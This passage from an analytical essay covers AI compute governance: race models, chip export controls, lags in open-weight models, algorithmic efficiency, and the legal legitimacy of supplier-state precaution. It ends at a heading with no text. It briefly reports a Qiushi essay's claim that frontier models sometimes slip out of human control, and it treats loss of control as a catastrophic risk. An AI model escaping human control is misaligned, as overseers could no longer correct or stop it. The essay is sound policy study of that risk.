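Lifting a restriction would not bring back the people who died during it, and chip factories that went unbuilt because of it would take years to build. Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, especially under a worldwide agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. For example, officials could keep postponing a launch because each time the date arrived, the danger would be immediate and the benefits distant. The enforcement system could also outlast its purpose, and Bostrom and Carlsmith both worry about the power it would concentrate.

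Lifting the restriction wouldn't return the world to where it was. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the restriction, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and people would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

Failing to restrict compute can also be hard to reverse, because chips keep spreading and nobody can recall a dangerous model once someone has copied it.

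The option-value argument is therefore strongest for measures that keep both choices open. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", or giving governments the ability to restrain development if stronger evidence shows they need to. Supplier states could register large clusters, make inspection a condition of chip sales, and develop ways to verify that a data centre has stopped training. These measures would delay few medicines, and governments could drop them more easily than a ban. The measures would have to start early, though, because a supplier state can attach conditions to a chip much more easily before it ships than after.

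## Provoked races, substitution and developers out of reach

A supplier state that attaches conditions to its chips also gives buyers a reason to look for chips without them. Opponents of restriction argue that such reactions could increase the world's AI risk, even if restriction causes no war and no patient dies because a cure is delayed.

### How a restriction can backfire

Excluded states may build their own chip industries. This takes many years, but once they succeed, the supplier states permanently lose their leverage, including their ability to insist on inspections. A restriction that comes too early could therefore make a later one impossible.

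Developers who can't get chips also have a strong reason to find methods that need fewer of them, which would make a fixed limit obsolete sooner.

Work may also move to less careful developers. Suppose ten projects each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, or about 5% together, and supplier states stop all of them. Some then restart in places where each carries a 1.5% risk. The restriction lowers the total risk only if fewer than about one in three projects moves.

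People worry most that restrictions will make some governments afraid of falling behind. Those governments may spend more and test less, and the countries in the lead may then hurry in response.

Suppose a restriction removes 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk but has a 30% chance of provoking a race that adds 10 points. The expected harm from the race is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the restriction has a net benefit of 1 point. It breaks even if the chance of a race is 40%, and does net harm if the chance is higher.

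This sum assumes that the restriction still removes its 4 points during a race. If a race would also cancel that benefit, the result is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 points, and the restriction does slightly more harm than good. Supplier states therefore need to consider both how likely a race is and whether their limit would hold during one.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large shared danger would not make rivals hold back, although many people expect it to.

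Two countries in Tan's model are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

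- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Tan sets *S* close to zero, assuming that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else. Leading is then better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let π be 80%, *V* 20, *I* 10 and *D* 100. The leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and the follower −20. Each country would rather lead than follow, so both hurry to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

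Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 37.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader in its own right. If *D* rises to 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy against their own interests.

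The incentive is stronger for a country that believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With *D* at 100, deploying first reduces its expected losses by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would therefore want to go first even if the prize were tiny, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make it hurry more.

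Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave these payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. The first is a deposit that developers lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the leader wait as long as a planner who cared about both countries would. Nobody could pay that if *D* is global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is for the leader to promise the follower a share of the prize. In the example with *D* at 100, a 40% share would be enough.

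Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that sees its rival is years behind can take its time. But near the end of a race, a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. Its model also has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, but each chooses once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if it paused.

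A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state *C*, which can be larger than 1. Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s* is its own level of safety and *s*′ its rival's. The level is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The results depend mainly on *C* and on how far ahead the frontrunner is. The table applies the formulas to a winner-take-all contest between states that have little doubt that superintelligence is possible.

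| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both states do the same | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | The frontrunner pauses even against a racing laggard if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

When the states are level, both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to match the other's choice to race or pause, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever they expect of each other.

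If the frontrunner has a 90% chance and *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion".

The table implies that chip controls that widen the leader's advantage make the leader more willing to pause alone but the laggard less willing to join a pause, because a state that is far behind has little to lose by gambling. As the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, the harm from a catastrophe must more than double to keep the laggard in the agreement.

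Sharing the prize helps here too. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equals drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

The optimism comes partly from Roussel and colleagues defining a pause as perfectly safe and assuming it delays nobody's benefits, because one of the two states still wins. They also base the 15% risk on their own interpretation of surveys that did not ask about this situation. If racing carried a 5% risk, the threshold between equals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

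They argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since then, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence shows growing concern, mostly in Western countries, but not that any government would give up a chance of supremacy, which is what *C* is supposed to measure. Aguirre, a member of the group, has proposed a cap of his own.

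### Why the two models disagree

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one country holds back, the other will deploy. Under that assumption, waiting doesn't improve safety, and no country can compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys. Roussel and colleagues let both states choose before the race starts, and a state that pauses makes its own victory safe. Tan acknowledges how much this timing matters, citing a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries also choose before the race. In that model, cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

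The models therefore disagree mainly about whether a country that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. Control over chips could change the answer. If supplier states can prevent a rival from training a dangerous system, Tan can no longer assume that the rival will deploy one, and the choice is no longer between leading and following. Tan's assumption becomes realistic again if the rival can get chips elsewhere or manage with far fewer.

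Both models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interest. They also expect that adding states would make a stable pause less likely. Tan thinks adding players would not change the main result, since all of them would suffer the catastrophe.

### The record since October 2022

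The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a test of how a state reacts to being excluded.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. The controls probably explain part of that difference, but American companies have also been spending heavily on data centres and would have led without any controls. New computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, so a country with a small, constant share of it still gains compute quickly.

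Chinese firms have responded by making more chips of their own. Some of their designs are reportedly close to recent Western ones, but their usefulness depends on how many chips factories can make. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. That estimate is now old. It is hard to say how much of the Chinese effort the controls caused, since China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022.

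Smugglers have supplied some of the rest, though how many chips is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the American rule of November 2026 is meant to limit. Because those chips never enter China, the 10% figure understates the compute that Chinese developers can use.

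### The gap between leading and following models

If China has about a seventh of America's compute, its models might be expected to trail by years. The best ones trail by months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models. Raschka compared each one with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

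Other measures give somewhat different lags.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

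The trend is also disputed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* finds instead that the gap was smallest around January 2025. It also estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

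We can't tell from any of these figures alone whether the chip controls worked or backfired, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. A three-month lag could mean that the controls held back Chinese developers who would otherwise have caught up, or that the controls spurred on developers who would otherwise have been six months behind.

The figures also compare open models with closed ones, so they are not a direct comparison of China and the United States. Amazon can buy American chips freely, yet its open model is further behind than Moonshot's. Some Chinese models are closed, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

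Measuring the gap in months can also mislead when the leaders speed up. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. If the leaders began to gain 4 points a month, a follower still 8 points behind would lag by two months instead of four, even though the gap in points had not narrowed.

A benchmark score doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve or how many experiments it can run. Chip controls may limit both severely while hardly affecting the score of a country's best model.

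### How quickly algorithms erode a limit

Chinese developers have kept up partly by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its scores.

| Model | Developer's country | Release | Score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
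| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 146 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points more than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within about five months with roughly an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

Barnett's range of a 3- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability reflects two ways of measuring progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability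 with the least compute to date, and finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall.

The difference greatly affects how long a limit lasts. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and governments ban training above 10²⁴.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The faster rates are for catching up with something that already exists, which is easier than doing it first. Followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' output.

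New evidence suggests that even leading developers need less compute than outsiders thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Those models would have been well within Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. He wants regulators to look at capabilities and the pace of research as well as compute.

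*backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) called the news very bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute, secret projects are easier and a pause can't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take about two centuries to perform that much computation. For now, a limit could catch the most capable projects, but it would have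 to start low and fall quickly.

One alternative to counting operations comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's figures, but warns that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the limit. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit adjusts automatically when pre-training algorithms improve. But inspectors would have to get loss figures from the developer's own records,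 whereas they can estimate compute by counting chips.

A government could also try to slow algorithmic progress directly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some reason to think this would fail without limits on compute, because many past improvements helped more at larger scales. The same finding slightly strengthens the case for a compute limit. If the best new methods work well only in very large training runs, developers below the limit gain less from them.

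### Slowing the leaders and those who copy them

If the leading AI developers stopped, their rivals might slow down, because much of the rivals' speed may come from having someone to follow. Opponents of restriction often assume that the rivals would carry on at the same speed. During a one-year pause by the leaders, the best open-weight developers would catch up after three to six months. They would then have to stop if they could only copy, or would spend the rest of the year pulling ahead if they didn't need the leaders at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but MIRI finds that progress is much faster when catching up, which suggests that copying accounts for a good deal of the rivals' speed.

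Even so, if the leaders paused alone and the followers caught up, defenders would lose preparation time. AISI describes the gap in cyber capabilities this way because defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get open models of similar strength.

### A limit that the rival shares

The October 2022 controls are a poor test of precaution in one important respect, because they deny chips to a particular rival, however careful it is, while the United States builds as fast as it can. A Chinese developer can therefore reach the frontier only by finding other chips or needing fewer. It would have another way if chips were sold to any buyer that accepts inspection, which is the policy that passed Steel's consistency test. The developer would also have less to fear under that policy, since its American competitors would face the same limit.

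That argument is plausible but untested. The Chinese government might doubt that Washington would hold its own companies to the limit, and after several years of export controls it would have good reason to. It might also keep building its chip industry as insurance, even while complying.

A shared limit could apply to what companies do with their chips instead of how many they own. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run and publish how they divide their compute. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of compute it uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. The cut would also slow the search for better algorithms, which needs compute for experiments. They concede that a determined company could cheat their basic scheme, but argue that stronger audits could keep the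 error to about 6%. A rival would need to trust those audits, so the proposal is easier to apply within one country than between two.

There are signs that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could put human survival at risk and that today's frontier models already sometimes slip out of human control. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, this suggests that Beijing's estimate of *C* may be rising. But an essay is not a policy commitment, and a government can believe in the danger and still race, as Tan's model shows.

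Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, points out that collective precaution requires coordination. A country that gives up dangerous AI is still exposed to everyone else's, whereas a person who throws away a doubtful mushroom is safe whatever her neighbours eat. Precaution by one country may therefore achieve little, or even make things worse if a less careful country takes its place. Control of the chip supply makes coordination easier, because five governments can agree on terms of sale more readily than every country with an AI developer can agree to stop. But chip controls can't replace an agreement with China, which already has its own chips and developers, and models only a few months behind.

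## Whether supplier states may take precautions on everyone's behalf

Five governments may be able to agree on terms of sale for chips, but that doesn't give them authority over the buyers. Even if a precaution is warranted, they may not have the right to impose it. If your neighbour correctly suspects that your boiler is leaking gas, she still may not walk in and disconnect it. The gas company may cut off your supply, and most people accept this because the company follows published rules, treats every leaking house alike and reconnects the gas after a repair. They would object if it cut off only its competitors' offices. Supplier states can also cut people off, but it is much less clear that they meet the conditions that make the gas company's power acceptable.

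### The emergency argument

The case for letting supplier states act alone is that nobody else can act in time. An AI catastrophe would cross borders, so a restriction has to reach beyond one country. But a treaty that included everyone affected could take years to negotiate. It is sometimes acceptable to prevent a disaster without asking permission, as when a passer-by breaks a window to put out a fire.

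There is a good reply to the complaint that the buyers never consented, which is that leaving compute unrestricted also imposes risk on people who had no say. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, decide how much risk to run, and a farmer in Peru shares that risk without a vote. Lack of consent therefore counts against both options. But this argument justifies only what the emergency requires, which is a measure that holds off the danger until more countries can take part in the decision.

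International law has a doctrine of necessity for such cases. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously harm the essential interests of others or have contributed to the situation.

Hungary tried this defence after it abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube, citing the danger to water supplies and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it found that the dangers were too uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. A supplier state would have trouble on the same points, because precaution is meant for dangers that nobody has established, and the United States is home to many of the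 companies creating the danger from AI.

### Costs without a vote, and judges in their own case

If a drug regulator is too cautious, patients can complain to politicians who need their votes. A data-centre worker in Malaysia has no such influence over an American president. This is unfair, and it makes mistakes more likely, because officials who are barely affected by a restriction have little reason to notice when it is too strict.

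Supplier states would also have a conflict of interest. A government that decides who gets chips can favour its own companies while sincerely believing that it is protecting the world. Sunstein observed that interested groups use precaution strategically, citing European farmers who invoked it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops.

Companies face the same suspicion. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for pacing AI "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is about motives, so the danger could be real even if the charge is true, but it is a good reason to look at whom a rule binds. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic along with its American rivals, which counts against the charge, although large companies can usually afford compliance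 better than small ones. His support for continued chip controls on China is easier to criticise on these grounds, because Anthropic would gain from them and give up nothing.

Even honest governments could restrict too readily if each can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several parties can take a step by itself, the party most convinced that the step is right decides for everyone. The Netherlands, for example, could eventually limit everyone's supply of frontier chips by stopping sales of lithography scanners.

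Suppose a restriction is unwarranted, and each of the five supplier states has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it warranted. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, while the chance that three or more do is under 1%. If the restriction is warranted and each state has an 80% chance of recognising this, at least three will do so about 94% of the time. Requiring a majority therefore prevents most unwarranted restrictions and blocks few warranted ones. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the five share much of their evidence and Washington has a lot of influence over the other four.

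Emergencies also tend to last. When the main American export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. Congress passed a replacement statute in 2018, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still lists the 2001 order and an August 2025 renewal of the emergency among its legal authorities. The emergency could have lasted 24 years without any bad intent, because renewing it each summer was easier than working out what would happen if it ended.

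### Whether international law requires precaution

A legal duty to act might answer some of these objections, because supplier states could then say the law required their precautions. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that such a duty exists. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law, no longer confined to environmental law. For example, treaties on chemicals and biotechnology contain it, and European Union courts apply it to public health and consumer safety. The paper then argues that the alarm among AI experts is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's condition of serious or irreversible damage.

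The duty comes from the right to life in human rights law. That law requires states to protect people from dangers that private companies create, though it doesn't bind the companies directly. The danger need not be imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Courts have held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and Druzin and colleagues would extend this to AI. They leave open what form the regulation should take.

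On a weaker reading, the precautionary principle permits restrictive measures without requiring them. A state could then invoke the principle to defend its rules when another state challenges them. In a dispute over asbestos, for instance, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a qualified and respected source.

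International courts have moved toward recognising the principle, but slowly and mostly in environmental cases.

| Year | Body and subject | Position on precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | WTO Appellate Body, hormones in beef | Outside environmental law, it still awaits an authoritative formulation |
| 2006 | WTO panel, biotech products | No international court has authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law |
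| 2010 | International Court of Justice, pulp mills | It may help to interpret a treaty, but it does not reverse the burden of proof |
| 2011 | Seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | It is part of due diligence, and there is a trend toward making it customary law |
| 2024 | International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, climate change | States must apply it when they prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases |
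| 2025 | International Court of Justice, climate change | It guides the interpretation of states' climate duties and forms part of due diligence |

The weaker reading seems well supported. The duty to regulate AI is a much bolder claim, because it extends rulings about fisheries, mines and emissions to a technology whose danger experts dispute. Some legal scholars, including Arie Trouwborst, hold that the precautionary principle in general international law covers only the environment. In right-to-life cases about threats to a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights also applies a stricter test, asking whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues reasonably argue that a broader test applies to dangers facing society as a whole, but no state could be confident of winning with that argument.

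### From regulating one's own developers to denying chips to others

Even if the duty exists, it mainly concerns activity within a state's own territory. As Druzin and colleagues explain, a state must address cross-border threats that arise from its territory or from activities under its authority or effective control. The United States' duty clearly covers a training run in Texas, but a run in Brazil is Brazil's responsibility first, even if it uses American-designed chips.

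A supplier state could reply that selling the chips is itself an activity under its control. This is true and may justify some checks on buyers, much as a state that exports explosives should ask who wants them. But the sale becomes dangerous only through what the buyer later does, so the argument supports conditions on use better than an outright refusal to sell. The argument is also weak if the government making it lets its own companies train larger models with the same chips, since it is much more plainly responsible for those companies.

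The law of precaution also includes a duty to cooperate. In the *MOX Plant* case, Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. By analogy, a supplier state should share its evidence and try to agree on safeguards before it refuses to sell.

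The right to life can also count against a restriction. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use AI to improve health and contain disease outbreaks. A country whose hospitals lose access to compute could appeal to the same right that supplier states invoke.

### What trade law allows

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to prohibit or restrict exports, whether by quota, licence or other means, though it allows export taxes. A supplier state that limited chip exports would therefore need an exception, and there are two main candidates.

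Article XX covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. A state may not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade. A precautionary limit fits this exception fairly well, as long as the supplier applies the limit evenly.

China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, show why it matters whether a supplier state also limits its own buyers. China defended its export duties on health grounds and its quotas as conservation. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained, and in 2014 the WTO ruled against China, finding that the quotas served industrial policy rather than conservation. A supplier state that withheld chips from foreigners on safety grounds, but let its own companies buy without limit, would risk the same finding.

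Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or arms and military supplies, or be taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each state judges this for itself. In 2019 a panel disagreed in a case about Russian limits on goods in transit from Ukraine. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state.

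In December 2022, two months after the American chip controls began, China challenged them at the WTO by requesting consultations, the first step in a dispute. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for the organisation. Even a clear ruling against the United States might achieve little. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in 2019 and could not hear cases, so a losing state could block a panel's report by appealing it.

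Controls aimed at a military rival fit the security exception. A worldwide limit meant to protect everyone from AI belongs under the health exception, which requires the supplier to treat countries evenly. It fits the security exception badly because a danger that also comes from the supplier's own laboratories is not obviously an emergency *in international relations*.

### The European Commission's test

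The European Commission published guidance in 2000 on how to use the precautionary principle without letting it become an excuse for arbitrary decisions. The guidance doesn't bind other governments, but it was written for regulators who suspected one another of protectionism, which makes it a useful test here. It has six criteria:

- *Proportionality.* The measure should match the level of protection sought and should not aim at zero risk.
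- *Non-discrimination.* Regulators should treat comparable cases alike, wherever the product comes from.
- *Consistency.* The measure should resemble those already taken against similar dangers.
- *Examination of costs and benefits.* Regulators should compare acting with not acting, and may consider more than money.
- *Review.* They should revise the measure as science improves.
- *Responsibility for evidence.* They should settle who has to produce the missing evidence.

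According to Druzin and colleagues, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepts precautionary restrictions when the science is uncertain only if they are non-discriminatory and objective.

### Three American rules

The United States has issued three major rules on chip exports since January 2025 that can be put to this test.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide compute restriction. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close partners were largely exempt, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusals. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced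 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies.

The *H200 rule* of January 2026 introduced case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that shipments to China will not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. The buyer must screen its users, and a laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples in the United States before export. In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. Because chips from Taiwanese factories have to enter the United States for testing, the government can collect the tariff before they go on to China.

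The *remote-access rule* of November 2026 covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody ever enforced.

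| Rule | Main stated aim | Position of American companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Protect national security while spreading American AI among trusted countries | Limits on where they place chips, but none on what they train |
| H200 rule | Maintain American technological superiority | Supplied before Chinese buyers |
| Remote-access rule | Stop foreign rivals from using American computing power against US security | Exempt from the licences for the five countries |

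None of these aims is to protect humanity from advanced AI in general. The remote-access rule is precautionary in form, because officials are acting on what Chinese models *could* do, such as help develop weapons of mass destruction or disrupt computer networks. But they apply that reasoning only to other countries' models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which is a safety regulator.

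### How the rules fare

The remote-access rule does best on proportionality. It requires a licence for renting to Chinese companies only from 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips in one data centre or a linked group, so small customers are unaffected. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, because officials consider them less of a threat. A precautionary limit could well copy both features.

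The H200 rule's ceiling makes little sense as a precaution. It allows China up to half as many H200s as American customers receive, so if American purchases double, the Chinese allowance doubles too. The world's total stock of compute can therefore grow without limit as long as the United States stays ahead. The laboratory tests whether a chip performs as the exporter described, but doesn't examine what the buyer will train on it. The tariff doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and it gives the American government a financial interest in sales that it is supposed to judge on other grounds.

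As precautions against AI catastrophe, all three rules fail on non-discrimination. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company in Johor needs a licence for chips that an American company next door can have without one. Their models could be equally dangerous, and the American company's may well be more capable. Nationality is therefore a poor criterion for guarding against loss of control of AI, though it is a sensible one for guarding against a military rival.

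The H200 rule is also inconsistent as a precaution. Officials consider sales to data centres in China case by case, but they presume against sales of the same chip to a Chinese company's data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have security reasons for this distinction, but training a model in Shanghai rather than Kuala Lumpur does not make it safer.

The rules also show little sign that anyone examined their costs and benefits, as the Commission asks. The published explanation of the H200 rule estimates that it will add 100 licence applications a year and about 28 hours of paperwork. It does not estimate how the rule would affect the danger from AI, or what buyers abroad would lose if refused.

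The record on review is mixed. The H200 rule took effect without a period for public comment, which American law allows for export controls. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, but people can comment until 19 January 2027, so foreign companies can at least ask for changes. The government reconsidered the AI Diffusion Rule quickly, but it did so because of complaints about the rule's burdens, not because anyone had learned that AI was less dangerous.

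Exporters, chip factories and data centres must produce most of the evidence by investigating who their customers are and who owns them. This clearly assigns responsibility, but for the wrong kind of evidence, because a buyer can prove that it has no Chinese parent company but cannot qualify for chips by proving that its training runs are safe. Countries may also not know what they have to prove. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that American officials never explained why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

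These rules weren't meant as precautions, so they shouldn't be judged as failed ones, but nor can an advocate of precaution cite them as a precedent for restraint. They show that a supplier state can set thresholds, inspect chips and make buyers screen their customers. They also show that a government will use these powers to try to get ahead of its rivals when that is its goal.

### How importing states have responded

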